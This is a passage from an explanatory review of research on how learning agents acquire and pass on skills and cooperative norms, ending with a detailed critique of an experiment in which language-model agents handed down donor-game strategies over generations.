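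Each route worked equally well in either direction, so the agent's choice of direction could be used to test whether it was copying the expert. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown, which is strong evidence of copying. The agent also copied wrong routes, and kept following them after the expert had left. It had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had never had a reason to distrust one. In a population with a cooperative norm, an agent like this would presumably copy agents that break the norm as readily as those that follow it.

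### Skills that improve over generations

Bhoopchand's agents each learned from a ready-made expert. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead built chains in which each generation learned by watching the one before. They say culture has accumulated if the last generation does better than a single agent that has had as much experience as all the generations together.

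They built two versions:

- **In-context accumulation.** Every generation uses the same fixed weights. What an agent learns about the current puzzle is held in its network's temporary memory, and each newcomer starts with that memory blank. A generation lasts one episode.
- **In-weights accumulation.** Each newcomer starts with random weights and trains from scratch in a world where it can see the previous generation act. A generation lasts a whole training run.

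In both versions, a newcomer can observe its predecessor's behavior but does not inherit its weights, as it would in population-based training. The chance that the predecessor is visible falls from 100% to zero over the newcomer's lifetime, so every agent has to learn to act alone before the next newcomer observes it.

Cook and colleagues used three tasks: guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals on a grid in a hidden order, and finding a short route between cities whose positions were at least partly hidden. In-context accumulation beat a single lifetime on all three. The in-weights results were:

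| Task | Agents that learned from predecessors | Compared with a lone agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Ahead after one generation of accumulation | With five generations' worth of training |
| Goals | Ahead by the end of the chain | With training equal to four rounds of accumulation |
| Cities | Ahead after two generations, with little improvement afterwards | With five generations' worth of training |

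Part of the gain came from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time tends to be shaped too strongly by its early experience, and the lone agents stopped improving too soon. They did better when the researchers reset the last two layers of their networks. Learning from predecessors also helped, since combining it with resetting worked better than either alone.

The comparison slightly favors culture because it counts only one agent's experience per generation, though each generation had three to eight members. In the goal task, the researchers also picked the best member for the next generation to learn from. In the digit task, newcomers saw the whole previous generation and had to learn whom to follow, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the researchers' choice.

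Agents also need to balance copying and exploring. To prepare agents for in-context accumulation, Cook and colleagues trained them alongside a demonstrator that had access to the answer but made mistakes. In the digit task, agents whose demonstrator was too accurate later accumulated less, apparently because they relied on it and never learned to explore. If the demonstrator was too unreliable, they didn't learn to watch it. In the goal task, the best demonstrator was more accurate but still imperfect, probably because finding and following another agent is itself hard.

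### Why a cooperative norm is harder to copy

In both experiments, each agent earned its own reward, and none gained at another's expense. The same is true of *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, in which simulated foragers learn in parallel which mushrooms are edible, and a forager benefits from copying a successful one.

The 2022 version of Bhoopchand's work argues that an agent has no reason to watch an expert if it already sees everything that affects its reward, can treat each situation separately, and earns the same whatever the expert does. In the navigation task, the agent watches because the expert knows an order that is hidden from the agent. A norm adds another reason to watch, because other agents' responses directly change what an action is worth.

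In the simplified version of Cleanup, a cleaner gives up 10 apples and every player gains 4. A newcomer that copies a cleaner therefore loses 6 apples, while one that watches the cleaner and then waits in the orchard gains 4. Agents that learn from individual reward should learn to wait. Selective copying helps skills accumulate, but here it would erode the cleaning norm.

Punishment changes this if a newcomer that doesn't clean can expect to lose more than 6 apples. For a norm to last, agents then have to learn both how to punish and what others will punish.

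### Practice in punishing

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to punish. Eight agents at a time from each population of 12 gathered berries worth four points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only one point per berry. This delay made it hard to learn which kind was poisonous. Agents could also zap each other, in which case the zapper lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

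The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- **No rules.** Agents had to find out about the poison for themselves.
- **One useful rule.** Eating the poisonous berry marked the eater with a colour that only the other agents could see. Zapping a marked agent earned 15 points instead of costing 20.
- **A useful rule and a pointless one.** Eating one particular harmless berry had the same social consequences as eating the poisonous one.

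Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the useful rule they did, and the group then earned more reward in total, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. Adding the pointless rule increased total reward further between about 300 million and 600 million steps of the billion-step training. Köster and colleagues compared 15 populations that had both rules with 15 that had only the useful one, in ten successive periods. The difference was significant in three periods, and in two after correcting for the number of tests.

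The order in which agents learned explains this result. They first stopped zapping innocent agents, then became better at zapping marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, but an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The pointless rule produced more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing them. Punishment became more reliable, and agents then learned faster to avoid the poisonous berries.

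Two further results support this account. Among populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance. The researchers also put single agents in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents that had trained with both rules were quicker to zap the marked agent and more inclined to avoid the poison.

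This is good evidence that skill at enforcement carries over from one rule to another, but weak evidence about cooperation. Berries were plentiful, and an agent that avoided the poison was protecting itself. The designers also fixed the rules and rewarded the punishers. The fifteen points a punisher received were worth nearly four berries, and without the reward each punishment would have lost the punisher five points. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that punishment would evolve by itself. In Axelrod's simulation, where punishing lowered the punisher's own score, willingness to punish tended to fade.

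The experiment kept the same agents throughout, so the effect of replacing them is unknown. The pointless rule helped only while agents were still learning. Its benefit might last in a population with constant turnover, because some agents would always be learning, but newcomers who join skilled punishers might not need the extra practice.

### Learning what the group punishes

In Köster's experiment the environment decided what counted as an offence, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) the agents did. Each agent had an additional network, a classifier, which used an observation of another agent to predict whether the group would zap it. The classifier learned from a public record of every chance one agent had to zap another and whether it did. An agent received a bonus for zapping another if its classifier predicted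 that the group would do so, and a penalty twice as large if its classifier predicted that the group would not.

In one of the two test games, 16 agents shared a field of red, green and blue berries, which they could replant in any of the three colours. Berries of a colour grew faster the more of that colour there were, so a field of one colour produced three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents got two points for a red berry and one for any other, and the other half got two for a green berry and one for any other. The agents therefore had to agree on a colour, and each did better by eating while others planted. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and tended to turn grey when it ate, which made free riders visible.

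The other game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which the group benefited only if the cleaners concentrated on one kind.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In both games, agents with classifiers earned more on average than ordinary reinforcement learners, even after subtracting the damage from punishment. In the berry game, the most common colour filled more than half of the field on average. The amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped and when.

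The norms were arbitrary because they grew out of whatever the agents happened to punish early in training. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. For a rough calculation, suppose an evenly mixed field yields 100 berries and everybody eats the same share of each colour. The berries are then worth about 133 points. A blue field yields 300 berries worth 300 points, and a red field yields 300 worth 450. A blue norm is therefore much better for the group than no norm, but it gives them a third less than a red one.

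Unlike the work on skills, the experiment includes a conflict of interest, since an agent could gain by letting others plant or clean. But the designers solved half of the problem in advance by giving every agent a built-in reason to punish as the group does. In the terms used for the donor game, this ruled out much of the second-order free riding.

The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a certain point. When the classifiers kept learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They don't know why, but one possibility is that agents forget how to recognise an offence once nobody commits it.

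A norm that works well removes most of the examples from which newcomers could learn what the group punishes, which would be a serious problem under turnover. Newcomers might supply new examples through their own mistakes, if the older agents still remember to punish them. A public record would probably help too. Agents that learned only from the zapping they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but worse than those with the full record.

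### Norms in a population with turnover

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) came closer to testing inheritance, because its agents died and newcomers replaced them.

| Experiment | Can an agent gain by not doing what it has learned? | Turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | No | None, though the expert leaves |
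| Cook and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Köster and colleagues | Hardly, since the useful rule protects the agent itself | None |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Yes | None |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | It could earn more apples, but a built-in penalty deters it | Yes |

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learners, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents plan ahead with a model of the world and use Bayesian inference to work out which of 68 possible rules the others are following. To make this manageable, each agent assumes that everyone follows the same rules. An agent also receives an internal penalty when it breaks a rule it believes in.

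The agents shared apple orchards and a river that needed cleaning. Five rules applied at first, including a ban on emptying an orchard, a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and a duty for farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. Groups with these rules earned more than groups without them, and far fewer of their orchards dried up.

After watching three experienced agents for 300 steps, a newcomer identified on average 83% of the five real rules, whereas earlier reinforcement-learning methods had needed millions of steps to learn most of them. However, only 32% of the rules the newcomer believed in were real. Some of the others were slight variations on real rules, and some came from coincidences. For example, agents concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept pollution from ever getting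 that high.

In the turnover experiment, six agents of different ages filled three roles, with two agents in each. When an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a newcomer took over its role, starting with a low prior for every rule. Earnings had no effect on which agents were replaced, so there was no selection. The ban on emptying an orchard survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning faded even when agents lived for 600 steps.

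Everybody obeyed the ban, so a newcomer could learn it from five agents, but the duty to clean applied only to cleaners, so a new cleaner could learn it from just one. Every ten steps, the agents also drew a new set of rules to follow, according to how probable they thought each rule was. A cleaner who was unsure of the duty would therefore often stop halfway, and the next newcomer saw even less cleaning. This resembles Griffiths and Kalish's chains of samplers, in which learners who see little evidence quickly fall back on their prior. Here, the agents' prior was that each rule was unlikely.

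The norm might have survived if agents had stuck to a duty until they finished it. Helping in the donor game is also a duty, but every player has it in turn, so a newcomer would have more agents to learn from than a new cleaner did.

Because of the internal penalty, the experiment tests only whether knowledge of a norm survives as agents are replaced, not whether the motive to follow it would. Wang and colleagues' Cleanup populations faced a social dilemma and also had agents replaced, but the program copied weights to the newcomers, so none had to learn the norm from others.

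All of these experiments used small systems from before 2025. Research on agents that learn norms has continued. For example, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) concerns agents that work with people. Vallinder and Hughes's donor-game experiment did combine a social dilemma, turnover and learning from predecessors, but its agents were language models that passed on their strategies as text.

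## What happened when language-model agents handed down donor-game strategies?

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had populations of language-model agents play the donor game for ten generations, and each newcomer read the strategies of the agents that had earned the most. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually became more generous over the generations, agents on Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed, and agents on GPT-4o gave little at the start and even less at the end. All three models are long out of date. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cover newer ones.

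### The game

Each population had 12 agents, all running on the same model. Every agent started with 10 units of a resource and played 12 rounds. In each round a program paired the agents, and the donor in each pair decided how much of its resources to give up. The recipient got twice that amount. Agents switched roles each round.

Each agent was instructed to finish with as many units as possible and told that the best-performing half would survive to the next generation. It was not instructed to cooperate. Agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to stop giving just before the end.

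Before deciding, a donor saw how much the recipient owned and a record of up to three past donations. In round four, for example, a donor paired with agent A might read that A gave 60% of its resources to B in round three, B gave 50% to C in round two, and C gave 50% to D in round one. The record included only one of A's own donations, the latest, because the earlier entries described other agents.

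The second step makes justified punishment possible, because a donor who sees that A gave B nothing can check whether B had given C nothing. Vallinder and Hughes wanted the record to hold only the information needed for such a norm, partly because the models did not seem able to use a full history.

They also wanted to exclude direct reciprocity, in which two players repay each other for earlier meetings, and they write that no agent ever faced the same partner twice. That can't be literally true, because alternating roles split the population into two groups of six that take turns giving to each other, so each agent has only six possible partners for 12 rounds. At best, a schedule can ensure that nobody *gives* to the same recipient twice. The repeat meetings probably mattered little, because each donation prompt contained the agent's strategy and the record, but no memory of the agent's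 own earlier meetings.

### How newcomers got their strategies

Before the first game, each agent read the rules, reasoned step by step and wrote its strategy in one sentence. All 12 agents were copies of the same model, but their strategies differed somewhat because the model's output was partly random. The program showed each agent its own sentence again before every donation it had to make.

After the game, the six richest agents survived and kept their strategies. The program replaced the other six with newcomers. Each newcomer received all six survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice to create its own strategy. Then the 12 agents played again.

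Each generation therefore passed half a dozen sentences to the next, and every newcomer learned from six veterans. In Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with both researchers, host Nathan Labenz points out that newcomers also had the advantage of seeing what the veterans planned to do before choosing their own strategies. A newcomer among agents who give to everybody could work out that giving nothing would leave it with the most resources.

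Each agent competed for selection only with the other 11 in its population. A rich population left no more offspring than a poor one, so the experiment lacked the competition between groups that can favour cooperation.

An agent that receives in the last round has a large advantage over one that gives. If everyone gives 80% every time, the last recipients end with about 9,700 units each and the last donors with about 1,100. To correct for this, the researchers had each generation play the game twice from the beginning, so that every agent was a last-round recipient once. They then ranked agents by their average over the two games.

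### Why a little more generosity makes a population much richer

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by how many units the agents had on average after the last round. The highest possible average is 30,720, which a population reaches if every donor always gives everything:

1. In round one, six donors give away their 10 units and have nothing left. The six recipients go from 10 units to 30. The average is now 15.
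2. In round two, the agents with 30 units are the donors. They own everything in the population and give it all away, so the total doubles.
3. The same thing happens in each of the ten rounds after that. The final average is 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10. For the cases in between, suppose that everyone always gives the same fraction f. Let D be what each agent about to give owns, and R what each agent about to receive owns. After a round, the donor has (1 − f)D and the recipient has R + 2fD. Then they swap roles, so

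new D = R + 2fD and new R = (1 − f)D

Starting with D = R = 10 and applying this 12 times gives the following averages.

| Share that everyone gives | Average after 12 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

A population that gives 80% ends up 31 times as rich as one that gives 40%. The growth compounds because each donation doubles when it is given, and the recipient can pass it on in the next round, when it doubles again.

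This makes average resources a misleading measure. Modest differences in behaviour become enormous differences in wealth, and an average over several runs mostly reflects the richest ones. If agents gave 80% in three runs and 40% in two, the five runs would average about 3,300 units, and the two poorer runs would contribute only 2% of that.

### Three models, three outcomes

The researchers ran five populations per model. According to Cognitive Revolution, Claude's populations ended with an average of about 3,000 to 5,000 units, Gemini's with a few hundred, and GPT-4o's with a few tens at most, not far above the minimum of 10. If all agents in a population had given the same share, that share would have been roughly 75% to 80% for Claude, 40% to 50% for Gemini and no more than about 20% for GPT-4o. These shares are only a guide because the agents gave different amounts to different recipients.

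For each model, Vallinder and Hughes also took the run that ended with the most resources and calculated how the share agents donated changed from one generation to the next.

| Model | Average change per generation, best run | Compounded over ten generations | All five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | About +47% | Three succeeded, two failed |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | About +12% | Several rose, then crashed |
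| GPT-4o | −1.65% | About −14% | All five declined slightly |

The third column assumes that the changes are relative, so a 4.35% increase would take 50% to 52.2% rather than 54.35%. The paper doesn't specify this, but percentage points hardly fit the results. If Claude's agents had started at around 50% and added 4.35 percentage points each time, they would have been giving nearly 90% by the end and would have finished with well over 10,000 units each, far more than in any run.

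These are the best runs, so they make every model look better than it usually was. This matters most for Claude, whose runs varied enormously. The paper describes Claude's improvement as reliable, which is too strong a word for three successes in five runs.

In the two Claude runs that failed, agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation. In the three that succeeded, they gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that populations below some threshold of initial cooperation are doomed to mutual defection. That is plausible, because agents who respond to one another's generosity can drive donations up or down. But with only five runs, the two least generous populations would be the two failures one time in ten even if the first generation's generosity had no effect. The paper includes graphs of ten more Claude runs, but not the first-generation donations that would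 allow a better test.

Cost was not much of an obstacle to doing more runs. A run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and 9 cents with Gemini, so the 15 main runs cost about $86. Gemini 1.5 Flash was in a much cheaper class than the other two models, so the results are weak evidence about which developer made the more cooperative models.

The results also do not explain why the populations diverged. The experiment had no neutral control, and Pilgrim and colleagues note that a bias in how each model rewrites strategies could have produced the trends.

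### What the strategies looked like

The paper prints three strategies per model from the first generation and three from the tenth. Claude's early examples all start by giving 40%, while its late ones start at 62%, 55% and 60%. GPT-4o's starting donations fell. Two early examples start at about 20% and the third at an unspecified "small percentage", while the late ones start at 6%, 1% and 6%.

Claude's first donations grew larger, and its strategies changed in other ways too. In one early strategy, the agent first gives 40%, then gives the average of the three donations in the record, within limits of 10% and 70%. If every agent did this, they would all keep giving 40%.

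In a late example, the agent starts by donating 62%. It then takes a weighted average of the record, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, and adds 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. If everybody did this, donations would reach the maximum by the third or fourth round. The agent treats recipients who gave less than 24% differently, donating only 25% to one who gave nothing.

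The change matters a lot to an agent considering whether to cheat. Suppose everybody else follows the same strategy and an agent with 100 units refuses to give on one occasion.

| | Early strategy | Late strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that others give to a cooperator | 40% | 89% |
| Share that the next donor gives to the cheat | 27% | 25% |
| Units the cheat saves by refusing | 40 | 89 |
| Units the cheat then loses as a recipient | About 34 | About 235 |

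(The last row allows for growth. When everyone gives 40%, the next donor owns about 127 units, and when everyone gives 89%, about 184.)

An agent that cheats gains slightly under the early strategy but loses heavily under the late one. Cheats are treated about equally badly under both, but they miss out on far more under the late one. A newcomer who read six strategies like the late one and thought carefully about them would therefore have a selfish reason to give. This calculation simplifies the experiment, since these are single agents' strategies and the rest of the population used others.

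The late strategy still makes no allowance for justified punishment. Suppose that A gave B only 30%, and that the third donation in the record was 90%. If B had given 90%, A was being stingy towards a generous agent, and the next donor gives A about 63%. If B had given 10%, A was withholding help from a cheat, but the next donor gives A only about 48%. A receives less for punishing a cheat because B's low donation lowers the average. If A gave less than 24%, the strategy ignores B's donation.

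Hughes describes something similar in the interview with Cognitive Revolution. In preliminary tests, Claude's agents seemed to punish justified and unjustified refusals about equally. Their norm therefore looks more like image scoring, with percentages in place of plus and minus one, than like any of the leading eight. Image scoring tends to break down in the long run, but ten generations may have been too few for that.

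GPT-4o's late example would keep donations low if every agent followed it. An agent using it starts by giving 6%, gives 7 points more if anyone in the record gave over 50%, gives 4 points less if anyone gave under 25%, and never gives more than 42%. Because that cap is below 50%, the agents could never qualify for each other's rewards. They would give 6% in every round and end with about 14 units each. One early GPT-4o strategy has a similar problem. It starts at 20% and rewards only donations above 50%, so a population using it would drop to the strategy's 10% minimum in the second round and stay there.

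Gemini's example strategies contain almost no numbers. In the early ones, the donation is "moderate" and adjusted to the recipient's behaviour, and the late ones add details such as a "dynamic forgiveness factor". A newcomer could inherit such a strategy word for word and still have to decide how much to give, so the text did little to limit how far behaviour could drift.

Vallinder and Hughes take the growing complexity of the strategies, especially Claude's, as a sign that culture was accumulating. The added reward for generous recipients supports this, but some of the other additions could not have affected play. The late Claude strategy raises donations in the final 14% of rounds, although agents don't know when the game will end. Another strategy has a rule for rounds after the 15th, although the game lasts only 12. Newcomers had been told to modify the advice, and adding a clause is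 an easy way to do that.

### Paying to punish

In the main experiment, donors could punish an agent only by giving it less, which also saved them resources. In a second version, a donor could also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Spending 10 units on this punishment makes the population 30 units poorer, whereas donating 10 units makes it 10 units richer.

| Model | Share of encounters with punishment | Effect on average resources |
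| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose substantially |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Rose slightly from a very low level |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell from hundreds of units to tens |

Gemini's result is easy to understand because its agents punished in one encounter out of seven and destroyed much of what they had. GPT-4o's agents showed no sign of building up cooperation in this version either.

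Claude's result is harder to explain, because its agents punished each other in only about four of 7,200 encounters, or 0.06% (five runs of ten generations, each playing two games of 12 rounds with six pairs). Four punishments can hardly have made five populations richer. The threat of punishment may have been enough, especially as the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. The warning may also have changed how the model approached the game, even if the real risk of punishment had no effect. Or the five runs with punishment may have been luckier, since Claude's results varied widely both with and without the punishment option. The experiment shows only that Claude's populations did better when the option existed, which is weaker than Vallinder and Hughes's conclusion that Claude can make use of costly punishment.

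### Other stakes and a shorter record

The researchers also varied how much a donation was worth, using multipliers of 1.5 and 3 in place of 2. Cooperation still rose among Claude's agents, changed little among Gemini's and fell among GPT-4o's. The highest possible average, calculated as before, is about 1,080 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3. So too small a reward for cooperating does not explain why GPT-4o's agents held back.

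Shortening the record to only the recipient's latest donation had more effect. Cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the occasional gains among Gemini agents disappeared.

Vallinder and Hughes offer two explanations for this. The longer record may have let agents judge whether a refusal was justified, or it may simply have given them more information about how generous the population was. The second seems more likely for Claude, because its late strategy uses the extra donations only to calculate an average, and Hughes's preliminary tests found no sign that agents considered whether a punishment was justified.

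### How far the results reach

Vallinder and Hughes name four main limits of their experiment.

Half the population changed at once with each new generation, at fixed intervals. The researchers meant this as an idealised picture of users switching away from agents that do badly, or of developers updating them. In reality, these changes don't all happen at once.

Every population ran on a single model, but real agents will meet agents built on other models. In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder describes a first attempt at a mixed population. It started with four agents on each model, and each later generation added two newcomers per model. The population did only slightly better than GPT-4o's agents had done alone, and cooperation declined a little over time. Vallinder guesses that the GPT-4o agents first took advantage of the more generous agents, which then adapted by giving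 less. If that is right, a norm that works among copies of one model may fail when they meet agents built on a less generous model. This was only one variation, though, and Vallinder had not tried adding one or two GPT-4o agents to a Claude population that was already cooperating.

**The agents played only one game.** Models may behave differently in other social dilemmas. One model's training data may also have contained more about this game than another's.

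**The researchers tried few prompts, though Vallinder experimented informally.** GPT-4o's agents cooperated when he told them to, but reminding them that others would return their help made surprisingly little difference. Giving every agent a personality chosen to encourage cooperation worked much better. Yet none of these changes made GPT-4o's agents improve from one generation to the next, the way Claude's did.

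The agents also had unusually good information about each other. A program gave every donor an accurate account of what others had done, and nobody could lie or forget. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies agents that must rely on public gossip instead, one of the extensions Vallinder and Hughes proposed. The paper also calls the central record a weakness of the 2024 design, because agents that belong to different people and companies may not have one.

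## Why did populations built on different models diverge?

Claude's populations may have become more generous than GPT-4o's because they began that way, because their generous agents survived more often, or because their newcomers tended to make inherited strategies more generous. Luck and the wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Vallinder and Hughes discussed the first three explanations in their 2024 paper. They left newcomers' rewriting of strategies out of the short version they published in 2025, although their experiment hadn't ruled it out.

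### Starting generosity

The two Claude runs that failed began less generously than the three that succeeded, a pattern that would occur by chance one time in ten. But Vallinder and Hughes proposed a threshold of initial generosity only after they knew which runs had failed, and other features could also have fit the results, such as the stingiest opening strategy or how much the strategies differed. If five independent features each had a one-in-ten chance of fitting, at least one would fit 41% of the time.

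By the end of the first generation, the agents had already reacted to one another for 12 rounds, so a low first-generation average may be an early sign of collapse rather than its cause. A proper test would fix the threshold in advance, start many populations on each side of it, and count how many collapse on each side.

Even if the threshold is real, it would leave much of the divergence unexplained, because starting generosity is not a term in Price's equation. If newcomers copied faithfully and survival did not depend on giving, a population that began at 54% would stay there. A generous start can raise later donations only by changing who survives or how newcomers behave. In the best runs, Claude's agents started out not much more generous than Gemini's, but their donations grew more than three times as fast.

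### Survival and rewriting

In Claude's best run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. This would make sense if norms in Claude's populations rewarded generosity and those in GPT-4o's did not. But Claude's six generations are weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. GPT-4o's two are more suggestive, since a fair coin lands heads two or fewer times only about 5% of the time. The count also ignores the size of each generation's change, and a population in which the generous win narrowly six times and lose badly four times will become less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. Looking only at each model's best run also favours cases where generous agents happened to do well.

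The same runs contain signs of transmission bias. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the previous generation's survivors, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. The evidence is anecdotal, but the bias would not have to be large. Suppose that agents give 50% on average and that this rises by 4.35%, as in Claude's best run, to 52.2%. Selection or rewriting could produce the whole rise alone:

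| | Eliminated agents gave | Survivors give | Newcomers give | New average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection only | 47.8% | 52.2% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Rewriting only | 50% | 50% | 54.4% | 52.2% |

A full record of donations may not be enough to tell these cases apart, because how much an agent gives in the donor game depends on the other agents' behavior as well as its own strategy. An agent whose strategy is to give ten percentage points more than the recipient last gave will give 50% among agents that give 40%, and 90% among agents that give 80%. So newcomers can look more generous than the last generation's survivors only because they play in a more generous population.

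Newcomers also saw each survivor's score next to its strategy. They could copy the highest-scoring survivor and ignore the other five, in which case selection would also be acting when newcomers rewrote the strategies. They knew their goal was to finish with as many units as possible. If Claude's newcomers gave more because they worked out that cheats in this population lose heavily, they were responding to payoffs, and the rise in giving would not show a built-in tendency to give.

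### A control without selection

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues ran the missing kind of control, in which survivors are chosen at random, but in their arithmetic market rather than a cooperative game. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points when they fined wrong answers and fell when they charged for tokens. With survivors chosen at random, it still rose from 38% to 67%.

The researchers told the model to rewrite each prompt "with variation", and the original prompt contained only an instruction to submit a numeric answer. They never asked for accuracy, but the average answer in the control grew from 310 tokens at the start to 383, and longer working generally improves a model's arithmetic.

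The rise in accuracy may still be due to chance. Its uncorrected p-value is 0.039, so a change at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if rewriting had no consistent direction. But this was one of 12 tests, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.117. The test statistic implies that accuracy rose in at least seven of the ten runs, so the lack of significance doesn't show that there is no bias, and more runs would settle the question.

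Selection clearly mattered as well, because final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the control's 67%. The control probably overstates how much rewriting contributed to the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors, because it involved far more rewriting. In the control, the researchers replaced two agents per round at random, about 48 per run, while only about 19 agents per run went bankrupt in the market that fined errors. If the effect is proportional to the number of rewrites, rewriting accounts for about 11 of the 57 points, or a fifth.

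Rewriting had more chances to produce a trend in the donor game than in the control. Each run of the donor game had 54 newcomers in a population of 12, so each place was refilled 4.5 times on average, against 2.4 times in the control. A small bias in each rewrite could have added up to the trends that Vallinder and Hughes saw. The control can't show whether the donor game had such a bias, or in which direction, because it used a different model and task and its agents knew nothing about how their payoffs were determined. But it does show that a trend across generations is not by itself evidence of selection.

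### Luck and wording

Luck can matter a lot in a group of only 12 agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations in which pairs of agents earned points by choosing the same word. In small populations, early accidents largely decided which word won. Above a certain size, the same word won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. No agents were replaced in these simulations and none gained by defecting, so these sizes don't carry over to the donor game, but 12 agents may well be few enough for luck to matter there.

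Luck explains the spread among Claude's runs better than it explains the difference between models. GPT-4o's populations declined in all five runs. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would have moved in the same direction only one time in 16.

Prompt wording could affect the difference between models, because models respond differently to the same sentence. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents pay into a shared pool to avert a possible disaster. When the risk of disaster was zero, paying was pointless, but with neutral wording Claude Haiku 4.5 still paid 18 of its 40 units on average, and Grok 4.20 paid nearly all of them. After the researchers added that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, Claude paid 0.3 units and Grok still paid 36.7. The donor-game prompt also gave every agent a selfish goal. Different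 instructions might have changed the size of the gaps between the three models, or their order.

The wording of the request to rewrite may matter even more. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid version, so there was no selection. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a chain produced an average of 269 different programs when they asked for "exploratory modifications", but 44 when they asked for a "slightly restructured" program, because the model kept returning to versions it had already written. The starting program made only a modest difference.

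Some differences between models persist when the prompt changes. Gurkan and colleagues compared seven models with four prompts each, and the models that explored most under one prompt generally did so under the others, though each combination had only one run. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models in a social dilemma fell into a self-interested and an altruistic type under every prompt variation. Prompt wording therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole divergence, but Vallinder and Hughes's 15 main runs all used the same prompts, so they can't show how much of it wording explains.

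### Experiments that would separate the causes

The simplest addition would be a neutral control, with six survivors chosen at random in each generation. *Neutral evolution* (2011) proposes a similar null model for language change, in which copying occurs without selection. The experimenters would also have to hide or shuffle the scores in the donor game, because newcomers who saw the real scores could still favour the strategies of rich agents. At 2024 prices, ten control runs with each of the three models would have cost about $172.

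Vallinder and Hughes also suggest comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population. Experimenters could place each survivor and each newcomer in turn among the same 11 scripted partners, with the same records to read. Differences in giving would then come from their strategies rather than their partners. This would measure how newcomers change the strategies of the agents that survived, whereas a neutral control also includes rewritten strategies that selection would have removed.

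Newcomers built on one model could also inherit the strategies of another. In *GlossoGen*, a newcomer running on Llama-3.3-70B took over a role in a group of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that had developed a compressed language. Llama agents had never developed such a language among themselves. The newcomer did worse on average than newcomers built on stronger models, but it improved with the number of earlier rounds it could read, and it did reasonably well in some runs. So a model can partly adopt a practice that it would not have created.

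| Experiment | Expected if selection caused the trends | Expected if rewriting caused them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random survivors, scores hidden | The trends disappear | The trends continue |
| Survivors and newcomers play the same scripted partners | Newcomers give about as much as the survivors they learned from | Claude's newcomers give more, GPT-4o's give less |
| GPT-4o newcomers read strategies from a generous Claude population | Their strategies start out about as generous as those they read | Their strategies are less generous straight away |

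Results from mixing models would be harder to interpret because each agent's model both writes its strategy and carries it out. If GPT-4o newcomers gave little after reading Claude's strategies, they might have rewritten the strategies badly or followed them loosely. Experimenters could separate these explanations by testing all four combinations of the two models as writer and player. This test would matter most for strategies as vague as Gemini's.

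Another option is to change how selection works without changing how prompts are rewritten. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, by a team that includes Vallinder and Hughes, in which prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. At least in that setting, selection can evidently outweigh any bias that rewriting introduces.

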